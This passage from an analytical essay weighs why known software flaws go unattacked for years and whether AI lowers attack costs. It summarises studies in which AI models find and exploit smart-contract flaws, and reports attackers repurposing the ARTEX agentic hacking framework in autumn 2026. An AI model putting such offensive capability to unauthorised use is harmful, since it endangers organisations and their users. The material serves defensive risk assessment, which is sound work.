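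Criminals also used default passwords in those years, on a smaller scale. In August 2016, a program called Mirai began trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords on devices all over the internet. At its peak, it controlled about 600,000 hijacked devices. Its operators used this network, called a botnet, to flood websites with traffic until they stopped responding. On 21 October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for many users.

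The researcher's feat in 2012 shows that the skill had been available for at least four years. Mirai's three creators also had a commercial motive, which helps to explain the first Mirai botnet. They rented it out for attacks and wanted to knock rival Minecraft servers offline. At the end of September 2016, one of them published the program's code. Many more botnets followed because people could now build their own versions without the skill to write the program themselves.

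### What ended each quiet period

| Weakness | Publicly known | Wave of attacks | Quiet period | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by encryption | 1996 | 2013 | 17 years | Payment: bitcoin |
| SS7 | 2014 | 2017 (size unknown) | About 2 years | Tools: access for sale |
| Hyundais and Kias without immobilisers | 2011 | 2021 | 10 years | Publicity, which also supplied a new motive |
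| Default passwords | 2010 | 2016 | 6 years | Tools: Mirai's code |

The start dates are debatable. Counting from the 2008 demonstration of phone tracking would give SS7 a quiet period of eight years, and few people knew in 2011 what the missing immobilisers meant. But in all four cases the weakness was usable from the start, and the attacks began because something else changed; a given car, for example, had the same ignition lock in 2022 as in 2012.

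### How often attackers use a published flaw

These four cases are a biased sample, since they are well known only because the attack came. The 1996 paper may also contain a warning that came to nothing. In it, Young and Yung described a virus that splits its private key among many infected computers, so that no single victim can recover it. That idea has never become a criminal industry. The four cases can therefore show how quiet periods end, but not how often they do.

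The CVE list of known software flaws is a better basis for estimating how often known weaknesses are attacked. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a public model that estimates the chance that each flaw on the list will be exploited in the next 30 days. Its developers collect reports of attacks to train it. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) found that 5.8 per cent of published flaws had at least one attack in this data by May 2024. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a similar figure of 5 per cent.

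The newest figure from the makers of EPSS is lower. In May 2026 Empirical Security (2026) announced a new version of the model and stated that only about 1 in 40 published flaws is ever exploited. That is too low if "ever" has its normal meaning. One in 40 of the 318,000 flaws published by then is about 8,000, but the EPSS data already contained 13,807 exploited flaws two years earlier. Even if nobody had attacked another flaw since 2024, the share ever exploited would be 4.3 per cent. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* uses the same number, 0.025, only as the score that a random guess would get in a test of the model. Such a score normally equals the share of exploited flaws in the test data, so the 1 in 40 probably refers to flaws that people attacked during the test period.

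0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in early December 2026. By comparison, about 392,000 flaws have been published, based on adding the monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) to the earlier 318,000.

| Measure | Exploited flaws | Published flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS data, all years to May 2024 | 13,807 | 237,687 | 5.8% |
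| US list, early December 2026 | 1,814 | About 392,000 | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 only | 495 | About 35,000 | 1.4% |

The rows differ mainly because the compilers count different things. EPSS counts any attack that its partners' sensors detect, however minor. For half of its exploited flaws, attacks never reached more than 0.02 per cent of the organisations in the data. The US list requires firmer evidence and is meant to tell government agencies which flaws to fix. Neither source is complete, and when Cyentia Institute compared them in 2024, the EPSS data contained only 705 of the 1,117 flaws then on the US list.

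The shares also depend on how many flaws people publish. According to Epoch AI, that number rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,004 in October. If attackers had exploited the same number of new flaws in both months, the share would have fallen by three quarters without anybody becoming safer.

Attackers usually start early if they start at all. In the EPSS data, 40 per cent of the exploited flaws had their first recorded attack within a month of publication and 70 per cent within a year. Only 7 per cent went three years without a recorded attack. That is still about 970 flaws, but by then the list contained more than 220,000 flaws with no recorded attack.

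VulnCheck's additions in the first half of 2026 included 55 flaws that had been public for at least four years, or about 110 a year at that rate. About 170,000 published flaws were that old, so such a flaw has roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of a first known attack in a given year, and a less than 1 per cent chance over ten years.

The estimate leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and it averages over very different software. It also does not represent the four historical cases, which each affected millions of people or devices through a method, a protocol, a missing part or a bad habit rather than an ordinary coding mistake in one program. No catalogue lists all such weaknesses, attacked or not, so nobody can calculate the same rate for them. Their rate is probably higher, because a weakness with millions of targets is worth more effort to attackers.

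### What the cases and the rates imply together

The rates partly support the manager. Most published flaws have no observed attacks, and a flaw that has gone years without one will probably go another year without one. The four cases show that this forecast depends on the condition that kept attackers away, and that it can fail quickly when that condition changes.

Most of the danger may therefore come from the chance of such a change. Suppose the booking program has the average risk for an old published flaw, about 0.6 per cent over ten years, but there is also a 5 per cent chance that whatever protects it will disappear in that time. If an attack would then be 50 per cent likely, this adds 2.5 percentage points, about four times the average risk. The manager can get the 0.6 per cent from old records but can estimate the 5 per cent only by knowing why nobody attacks the clinics.

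A single change can also make attacks on many weaknesses more likely at once. Bitcoin made it easier to profit from access to almost any computer, whatever flaw had let the attacker in. An average attack rate from the years before such a change would be too low for all of those flaws. Including thousands of flaws with no recorded attacks would not correct the error, because the absence of attacks depended on the same condition in every case.

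### Which triggers AI can supply

AI can most clearly supply tools. In two of the four cases attackers lacked a cheap tool or cheap access, and AI models can now write exploits that used to take a specialist weeks. Some criminals did not need this help. VulnCheck (2026) reports that by January 2026 about a third of the flaws that ransomware groups had used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit, so these groups either wrote their own or obtained one privately. AI matters more for people who could run an attack but not write the program for it, like the later users of Mirai. It would have helped less with SS7, where the thieves needed a way into a phone company's network. An AI agent might break into an operator's network, but if it failed, somebody would still have to buy access.

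AI can replace part of what publicity does, because a criminal no longer has to hear about a weakness if an agent can find it. But adding to the number of known flaws seems to do little. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers were known to have used 14 of them (1.3 per cent), about the same as the 1.4 per cent for all flaws in the same half-year. Many of the 1,061 were only months old, so the figure will probably rise. The car videos worked by showing teenagers that others like them had succeeded and won attention for it, whereas a chatbot's instructions provide no such evidence and no audience.

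A new motive can come from AI agents themselves, as with the gym assistant. This would be a larger change than the one in Milwaukee, where the new thieves were people the police could arrest. AI does much less to give people new reasons to attack, although it can make existing reasons easier to act on.

Of the triggers for attacks, a way to collect payment is the one AI is least able to supply, but extortionists have had bitcoin for years. The lack of a practical way to collect ransoms, which kept ransomware rare until 2013, therefore no longer protects the clinics.

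## Whether attacks work like an efficient market

Instead of studying why nobody attacks the clinics, the manager could rely on the general rule that somebody would already have carried out any profitable attack. This rule combines premises 1 and 2, that skilled people would have found a usable flaw and then used it. In an old joke, an economist applies the same reasoning to a banknote on a busy pavement and walks past it, because somebody would already have picked up a real one. The reasoning works fairly well for the shares of large companies, and economists have studied what it depends on.

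### What makes a market efficient

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the efficient-market hypothesis holds that share prices immediately reflect all available information. Suppose a share costs $10 and public information shows that it will be worth $12 next week. People who notice this buy the share now, which pushes the price up to about $12 and removes the easy profit. Someone who thinks they have spotted a bargain in a famous company's shares is therefore usually wrong.

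The hypothesis needs four conditions, and attacks often fail to meet them:

- Many people compete to find bargains. Thousands of analysts study a large company, but the booking program has had one known outside reader.
- Searching is cheap. Large companies have to publish their accounts, while a criminal may first have to obtain a copy of the program.
- Anyone who finds a bargain is free to act on it. Buying a share is legal and breaking into a clinic is not, so many of the people able to find the flaw would never use it.
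- Winners keep their profits and can reinvest them. A successful trader can make a bigger bet the next day, but an extortionist has to launder the money first.

Unlike a banknote, which is gone once someone picks it up, a flaw is still there after a thief quietly uses it to copy patient records, and the thief can use it again. So even if the rule were true, an open flaw would not show that nobody had profited from it.

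### Why some profitable flaws always remain

Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that the idea of a perfectly efficient market is contradictory. Finding mispriced shares takes work. If every price were already right, that work would earn nothing, so people would stop doing it and nobody would keep prices right. They proposed that a market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough to pay the people who look for mistakes.

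The same argument applies to flaws. Suppose that searching a small program costs a criminal $2,000, that a search always finds a usable flaw if there is one, and that using the flaw brings in $20,000. Searching then breaks even when one program in ten has an unused flaw. If more programs have one, searching is profitable, and criminals search until they have used up the surplus. If fewer do, criminals stop searching until programmers' new mistakes make it worthwhile again. So the share settles at:

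share of programs with an unused, profitable flaw = cost of one search / income from one flaw

In this example, 100 out of 1,000 programs have an unused flaw that would bring in $20,000. Every criminal is still behaving rationally, because finding one such flaw means paying for ten searches on average. A manager who trusted the market completely should therefore start with a 10 per cent chance, rather than zero, that a program of this kind has a profitable flaw. The consultant's report would then raise that chance.

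### Attackers with too little money

Arbitrage means buying something where it is too cheap and selling it where it is too expensive, which corrects the prices. In textbooks it needs no capital and carries no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that real arbitrage nearly always needs capital, is usually risky, and is done by a fairly small number of specialists with other people's money. Arbitrage can fail when prices are furthest from their true value, because investors who see losses may withdraw their money before the price recovers. A large opportunity can therefore go unused even when experts know about it.

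Criminals have worse problems of this kind. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to prepare and has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in $5 million. The average profit is $150,000, but a gang needs $1.4 million, enough for 14 attempts, to have about an even chance of at least one success. A legitimate company might raise that from investors, but a gang can't safely show its plans to outsiders, and no court will enforce its contracts. An intelligence service has the money but may not be interested in the target.

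If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $1,000, the average profit would rise only from $150,000 to $249,000. But the money needed for 14 attempts would fall from $1.4 million to $14,000, which many more criminals could afford. For attacks that usually fail, AI may therefore matter more by letting attackers with little money take part than by raising the average profit.

### Unprofitable to attack but still insecure

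Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* separates three often confused properties. A price is efficient if nobody can predict which way it will move on average. A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit when its prices are wrong. For example, overconfident buyers may push house prices in a town far too high. An expert can foresee the fall but has no practical way to bet against a house, so prices stay too high. A system is adequate if people have already done the obviously worthwhile things, such as saving thousands of lives at very low cost.

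The booking program may be inexploitable in this sense. If thieves can't turn patient records into money, they are in the same position as the expert, and the flaw stays open. The manager could at best infer from the market rule that the flaw offers no easy profit, but the patients need to know whether anyone can read or change their records.

Yudkowsky also explains how a useful task can stay undone even when people compete hard. In a simplified model, a research project goes ahead only if it brings the researcher citations and the funder prestige, so nobody takes on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. Repairing the clinic flaw is similar, because somebody has to write the fix and 400 owners have to install it, and none of them earns anything by doing so.

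This kind of neglect can end suddenly. In the model, a single researcher who cares more about lives than citations will take up the neglected project if a funder is willing. Similarly, a single capable attacker who wants to hurt patients would be enough to end the clinics' years without attacks, even if the attack would make little money.

### Which attacks come closest to a market

Attacks meet the four conditions to very different degrees. The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, from the closest match to the worst:

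| Kind of attack | Rival searchers | Cost of searching | Freedom to act | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from cryptocurrency contracts | Many | Low, since much of the code is public | Illegal, but possible from anywhere | Immediate payment |
| Phone exploits for governments | Few, highly skilled | Very high | Sellers can find legal buyers | Up to millions of dollars |
| Extortion of small organisations | Few for any one program | Moderate | Illegal | Uncertain, and needs laundering |
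| Disruption of physical infrastructure | Very few | High, and may need special equipment | Illegal, and a state may retaliate | Usually no money without a ransom |
| Changing records to harm patients | Almost none | Moderate | Illegal, and abhorrent to most people | No money |

If a cryptocurrency contract has held $10 million for years without a theft, it is probably hard to steal from, because many people wanted the money and a theft would have shown up in a public ledger. The rule does not apply to the last row, because nobody is competing to harm the clinics' patients. The lack of such attacks reflects how few people want to carry one out.

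### What exploit prices show

Brokers buy zero-day exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. If exploits cost much less to make than buyers will pay, more people should make them, and the price should fall. A price that stays in the millions therefore suggests that few people can supply what the buyers want.

Prices have moved in the expected direction at least once. In 2019 the broker Zerodium cut its offer for an iPhone exploit that needs one click by the victim from $1.5 million to $1 million. According to 9to5Mac (2019), its founder said this was because iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market. Offers have since risen. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, with the 2024 maximum for exploits that arrive by text message and need no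 click. SC Media lists Crowdfense's 2024 offers as $5 million to $7 million for iPhones, up to $5 million for Android phones and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, later gave the same upper limits for both kinds of phone.

The rise partly reflects phones becoming harder to attack, but ForkLog also attributes it to buyers having more money and to Apple and Google releasing updates faster, so each exploit works for less time.

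Advertised offers are also a poor guide to what sellers receive. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) estimates that brokers have usually paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. The gap was much wider in the US Justice Department's case against Peter Williams, a former manager at a defence contractor. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million, but paid Williams $1.3 million for eight exploits, or about $160,000 each. The comparison is unfair to the broker, because the $20 million was a maximum and the eight exploits may have been of less valuable kinds. Williams had also stolen them from his employer, so the price did not have to cover the cost of developing them.

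A low price can mean that an exploit is easy to make or that few people want it. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveyed public price lists in early 2026, finds that exploits for edge devices, such as routers, cost much less than other kinds. Attackers do want these, since edge devices accounted for 14 of the 90 zero-days in Google's count for 2025. The low price therefore more likely means that the flaws are easier to find.

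For a phone maker, offers of $7 million are useful evidence that skilled people have a strong reason to search and that buyers still find exploits scarce. The published lists contain no such evidence about the booking program. If nobody has offered to buy an exploit for it, the most likely reason is that no broker has a customer who wants one, which would be true however easy the flaw was to find.

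### AI agents and new cryptocurrency contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds and pays out cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, and no person has to approve its payments. Someone who finds a flaw can often take the money at once. Researchers can measure how much a flaw is worth by running the theft on a private copy of the blockchain.

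In a December 2025 study, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used this method to look for profitable flaws that nobody had yet exploited. They started with the 9.4 million contracts that people had added to the Binance Smart Chain blockchain over the previous six months. They kept contracts for a standard type of token that had readable source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. On 3 October they ran two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on all of them.

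Each model found two unknown flaws, which together brought in $3,694 in the simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw, before any wages for the people who set up the search.

This is close to what Grossman and Stiglitz's argument predicts. Other people had already had a chance to search these contracts, and the remaining flaws were worth barely more than the cost of finding them. The $1,000 minimum would also have removed contracts that thieves had already emptied. Other searchers were clearly active. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the larger flaw, an anonymous outsider rescued it first and returned it to its owners. A thief used the other flaw four days after the AI had found it, and took about $1,000. (Nobody has shown whether the thief used AI, and DL News notes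 that such cases are hard to identify.)

But the larger flaw, worth about $2,500 in October, would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. Nobody took it then or during the next three months, although the code was public and a theft would have paid immediately. If a flaw worth that much can go unnoticed for that long under these conditions, a flaw in a clinic's booking program could plausibly go unnoticed for years.

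The $218 profit is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Without the larger flaw, the search would have lost about $2,300. The simulation also assumed that no rival took the money first. If a rival had taken it half the time, the average income would have been $1,847 and the average loss $1,629.

Another result counts against a highly efficient market, in which searchers should concentrate on the contracts that hold the most money and so find flaws in those first. Among 48 contracts robbed since the start of 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount stolen and the time between launch and attack. However, a contract may collect money for months before it becomes worth robbing, which weakens this evidence.

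### What a thief and a bounty hunter need to earn

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, also found that profitable flaws can stay open for weeks. They built a system called A1, in which an AI model reads a contract, writes an exploit, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and uses the result to try again, up to five times. Six models, with two runs each, reproduced 26 of 36 past attacks. The simulated thefts came to $9.33 million, of which one contract accounted for $8.59 million. For 18 past flaws, the researchers calculated how long the exploit would have worked before the real attack. Nine had been open for more than 24 days, and three for an hour or less. All 18 eventually led to an attack, so the sample leaves out any profitable flaws that nobody has found yet.

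Gervais and Zhou then asked who gains when both sides have such a system. Let c be the cost of scanning one contract, r the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, and V the amount a thief could take from one. A thief and an honest searcher scan the same contracts and are equally likely to find a flaw first. The thief gets V, while the honest searcher gets a bounty, which is a fraction b of V:

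thief's average profit per scan = r × V / 2 − c

honest searcher's average profit per scan = r × b × V / 2 − c

If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and the bounty is 10 per cent, the thief breaks even when V is $6,000 (2 × 3 / 0.001). The honest searcher needs ten times as much, $60,000. The difference grows if both reinvest. A thief who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a bounty of $10,000 pays for about 3,300.

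The assumed share of flawed contracts is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues found two in 2,849, or about one in 1,400. The other assumptions have a large effect on the thief's break-even point:

| Change to the model | Thief breaks even at |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $6,000 |
| Nobody else is searching | $3,000 |
| Ten equal searchers in total instead of two | $30,000 |
| Each scan finds 54% of flaws, the success rate of the best model tested | About $11,000 |

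The third row shows how competition protects contracts of moderate value. Once ten people are searching, the average searcher no longer earns enough from a $20,000 flaw to justify the search, so some give up. Some flaws worth thousands of dollars can therefore remain even in this unusually competitive market.

Gervais and Zhou warn that attackers may come to dominate unless bounties approach the full value of the exploit or defence becomes about ten times cheaper. That conclusion fits outsiders who search for a living, but it is too pessimistic for a contract's owners. An owner holding $100,000 of customers' money has all of it at stake, not 10 per cent, and has to scan only one contract. A scan costs $3, so the owner has good reason to run one before launch. Owners who have disappeared or never heard of such tools are a more serious problem. Xiao and colleagues found flaws in two contracts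 and could not reach the developer of either.

### Tests with newer models

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm announced another test, which used about 120 serious flaws that human auditors had found (OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best model at exploiting flaws succeeded with 72 per cent of those it faced, while the best at finding them found 45.6 per cent, so finding flaws was harder than exploiting them.

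The test is imperfect. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reviewed the test's data and reported that at least four of the flaws rated high-severity can't be exploited in practice. In March *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that the best agent detected 47.5 per cent of the flaws in the test but 65 per cent of those behind 22 real incidents. The flaws behind the incidents may be easier to detect, since they are ones that thieves had already found. Neither score counts false alarms, but false alarms matter less to a thief than to an auditor, because a thief can run each suspected exploit on a copy of the blockchain and discard those that make no money.

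The costs have also fallen. In June *CyberChainBench* (2026) reported that one model, DeepSeek V4, could check a contract for 5 cents, and that its simulated attacks made $44.7 million. That total comes from contracts that thieves had already robbed, so it does not show how much money remains to be taken. Most models identified the type of flaw in 31 to 38 per cent of cases, whether a check cost 5 cents or $1.77. Repair was harder, and the best model produced a working fix in only 23.4 per cent of cases. AI may therefore expose flaws faster than it can help owners fix them.

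### Efficient only at current costs

Even a perfectly efficient market removes only the opportunities that are profitable at today's costs. In the example with 1,000 programs, a search cost $2,000 and 100 programs had a profitable flaw that nobody had used. If AI lowers the cost of a search to $200, searching stays profitable until only one program in 100 has such a flaw. Criminals who do not know which programs others have checked will therefore keep searching until about ten flawed programs are left. They will attack about 90 programs that had looked safe, possibly within a short time, because the same fall in cost made all 90 profitable to find.

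Cryptocurrency contracts illustrate how many targets can lie just below such a threshold. In Gervais and Zhou's model, lowering the cost of a scan from $3 to 5 cents reduces the thief's break-even point from $6,000 to $100, or to about $300 if the cheap scan finds only a third of the flaws. Xiao and colleagues' $1,000 minimum excluded more than 20,000 of about 23,500 readable, recently traded contracts, which is seven times as many as they tested. A thief with 5-cent scans would have reason to search some of the excluded contracts, although each theft would bring in little.

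Costs were already falling quickly when Xiao and colleagues did their work. Across four generations of Claude models, released over about six months, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by roughly two thirds. If the cost of the whole search had fallen by the same proportion, the profit on the same two flaws would have risen from $218 to about $2,500.

The surge would end once criminals had used up the old flaws and had to depend on new mistakes by programmers. Defenders can also get to the old flaws first, as the anonymous rescuer did. For the booking program, the company would have to run one search, for the same $200 a criminal would pay, and then 400 repairs would have to be installed.

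## Whether attacks rose once AI made them cheaper

If cost kept attackers from exploiting old weaknesses, attacks should have become more common once AI made them cheaper. For about three years there was little sign of this. In the autumn of 2026 several governments reported a rise, but none published figures showing how much of it AI caused.

### The sceptics' case

In May 2025 Murray asked, "Where is all the AI-enabled cybercrime?" Losses from cybercrime were growing, but Murray saw no sudden jump that AI might explain. The cyber experts Murray had surveyed a year earlier had expected large increases in cybercrime by then. AI models had already been better than the average person at coding tasks for three years and at writing convincing emails for four.

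Murray weighed six explanations. Murray thought it unlikely that safeguards on AI models were stopping criminals, that criminals were slow to adopt new technology, or that they were all waiting for a better moment. It was more plausible, in Murray's view, that models did worse on messy real systems than in tests, and that ordinary cybercrime already paid too well to be worth reorganising. The sixth explanation was that AI helped with only some stages of an attack, such as writing the first email, and left people to do the rest. That explanation was much weaker by late 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out an entire attack on AISI's simulated network.

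In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026), Saxe applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. If cheap tools automatically led to attacks, there should have been large increases in manipulative messages from free chatbots, phone fraud using artificial voices, and misinformation from deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). All three increased to some extent, but Saxe thinks by far less than many people had predicted. People attack because they want something, and they choose the easiest way to get it. Most attackers already succeed with simple phishing, stolen passwords and published flaws, so a tool that finds new flaws doesn't remove any obstacle for them. This fits Allodi and Massacci's finding that attackers keep using old exploits for years.

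The comparison with chatbots is weaker. A chatbot saves a fraudster the cost of writing a message, but that cost was already low, and the fraudster still has to move the money out of the victim's bank. The whole fraud costs almost as much as before, so Saxe's examples don't show how attackers would respond to a large fall in the total cost.

### Fraud losses reported to the FBI

A reader replied to Saxe that the flood of attacks had come. The reader cited losses of $4.2 billion for 2020 and $20.9 billion for 2025 from the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects complaints from victims. The reader described this as a steady rise of 20 to 30 per cent a year, but a fivefold increase in five years averages about 38 per cent a year.

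The timing of the growth in losses doesn't suggest that AI caused it. The centre reported losses of $10.3 billion for 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that November. Losses grew by about 57 per cent a year in the two years before chatbots became popular, and by about 27 per cent a year in the three years after. AI may still have contributed, because growth might have slowed even more without it.

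The figures also add up the money that victims say they lost, so one theft of $10 million counts as much as 10,000 thefts of $1,000. They include investment and romance scams, which don't require anyone to break into a computer. They also rise when more victims complain. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages that deceived them, so even a perfect record of losses would not separate the two.

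### The rise in autumn 2026

As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and dated its start to September. The post is about what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are ready-made programs for running AI agents with hacking tools.

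The best-known framework is ARTEX, a free program for authorised security testing. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. Murray was therefore probably right that criminals are not slow to take up new technology. They seem to have been waiting for somebody to combine the separate steps in one usable program.

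The NCSC's evidence consists of incident reports from organisations in several sectors. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. The agency gave no number. It had also been expecting such attacks, having forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes by 2027.

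AI-assisted attacks can rise without the total number of attacks rising. If criminals make 100 attacks a month and go from using AI in five of them to using it in 50, AI-assisted attacks rise tenfold but the total stays at 100. The NCSC's statement that none of the weaknesses were new is consistent with such a switch. It also supports Saxe's view that attackers did not need new flaws. AI seems to have reduced the work of trying known methods on many targets.

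Richard Horne goes further, warning that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' exposure to such attacks to "tech on the cheap". If Horne is right, some victims should be organisations that attackers used to ignore. Most campaigns with published details don't show this. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert from November, describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another campaign targeted foreign ministries. Thieves and spies had good reasons to attack both kinds of target long before AI.

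### Reports from Japan and the United States

The largest published increase comes from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. The PHP flaws described below can't explain the increase, because the earliest known attempts to exploit them came on 17 October. But the number of reports can exceed the number of break-ins, since a single break-in at a supplier can oblige many of its customers to file reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is a judgement, as the regulator doesn't count AI involvement.

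On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns, under way since at least October, against organisations in several critical sectors. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI.) The notice is based on investigations and on reports to the bureau, and it gives no count. CISA, the American cyber security agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, calls these incidents cyberattacks, but Khandelwal points out that CISA's alert does not separate attempts from break-ins.

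That distinction can greatly change a total. In October a Chinese group known as Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them. Somebody could count this as one campaign, more than 200 attacks or nine break-ins. In another case, a group's AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT services. AI reduces the effort each attempt takes, so the number of attempts will probably grow much faster than the number of victims.

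Counts of the tool itself are an even less direct measure of attacks. ARTEX's repository came down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies spread. By 24 November, searches of internet data had found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the 8,427 pages belong to researchers and authorised testers.

| Source | What it measures | What could raise it without more attacks |
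|---|---|---|
| FBI complaint centre | Money that victims say they lost | Larger thefts, or more victims who complain |
| NCSC | Incidents that organisations report | Tools that are easier to notice |
| Japan's privacy regulator | Reports of breaches | One break-in that affects many customers |
| CISA | Incidents it responded to, possibly including failed attempts | More organisations that ask for help |
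| FBI notice | Campaigns known from reports and investigations | More attention to AI |

The number of attacks with AI has very likely risen, because the autumn reports have different limitations and are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction at about the same time. The evidence that attacks of all kinds have risen is weaker and comes mainly from Japan. The risk to the clinics also depends on which weaknesses they have. According to the FBI, the new attacks often chain together several minor configuration mistakes and try common passwords on many accounts. Such attacks would threaten a clinic whose receptionists share a password, but nobody has reported these attackers finding unknown flaws in little-used programs.

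### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the middle of this rise, a very widespread weakness became public, but the mass attack many people expected did not follow. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, let an outsider run code on a server without a password. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had been there for more than a decade. Researchers had noticed several of the bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed unfixed. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI.

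The people who judged the bugs in 2024 had more evidence than the clinics' manager, since they had examined the code as well as the record of attacks, but they were still wrong. An expert's failure to build an exploit may reflect the limits of the expert's methods as well as the difficulty of exploiting the flaw.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before PHP's maintainers published the fixes on 21 October. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed.

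Several groups used decoys to observe the attempts, and the design of the decoys determined what they could observe. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes decoys that record requests but contain nothing an attacker can break into, so they could not have recorded a successful attack. They recorded their first attempt about 16 hours before the fix, three days after attempts had begun elsewhere.

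Other decoys ran real PHP. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins by 26 October on decoys of this kind, which he had deliberately set up to make the attack easy. Meanwhile, a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses. The two counts come from different decoys, so dividing 35 by 50,000 would not give a success rate.

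By 26 October, no one had publicly reported a confirmed break-in at a real organisation. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

Two days later, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (Lakshmanan, 2026) described an attack that the security company Dream had traced to 25 October. A suspected Chinese group had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network. The break-ins had already happened by 26 October, when none had been reported.

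The group, which apparently used AI to write its programs, narrowed its targets step by step:

| Step | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Management page exposed to the internet | About 19,000 |
| Answered a scan with version information | About 5,000 |
| In four chosen countries and running a suitable version | 240 |
| Attackers took full control | 25 |

Even the exploit the group wrote for this one make of firewall worked on only about one in ten of the 240. This helps explain why mass attacks did not come at once. An exploit that worked on one configuration of PHP often failed on another, so attackers could not use one program against most of the web. In the cost models' terms, the fixed cost was high and an exploit covered only part of the population.

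Defenders had also prepared. The largest web hosts received the fixes before the public did, under an agreement that mostly stayed secret. Other organisations reacted to the alarm, and banks in Japan took services offline. The available evidence can't show how much each of these helped, because they all happened in the same few days.

Some of the protection may be temporary. By late October the security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard configurations. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw that again lets attackers run code on a server under certain conditions. On 3 December TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) still raised the question of whether October had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

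The case is evidence against the simple forecast that AI and a widespread flaw will together lead to mass attacks within days. It is much weaker evidence against the view that cost limits attacks, because this attack was still expensive to carry out on many different systems.

### What AI does for defenders

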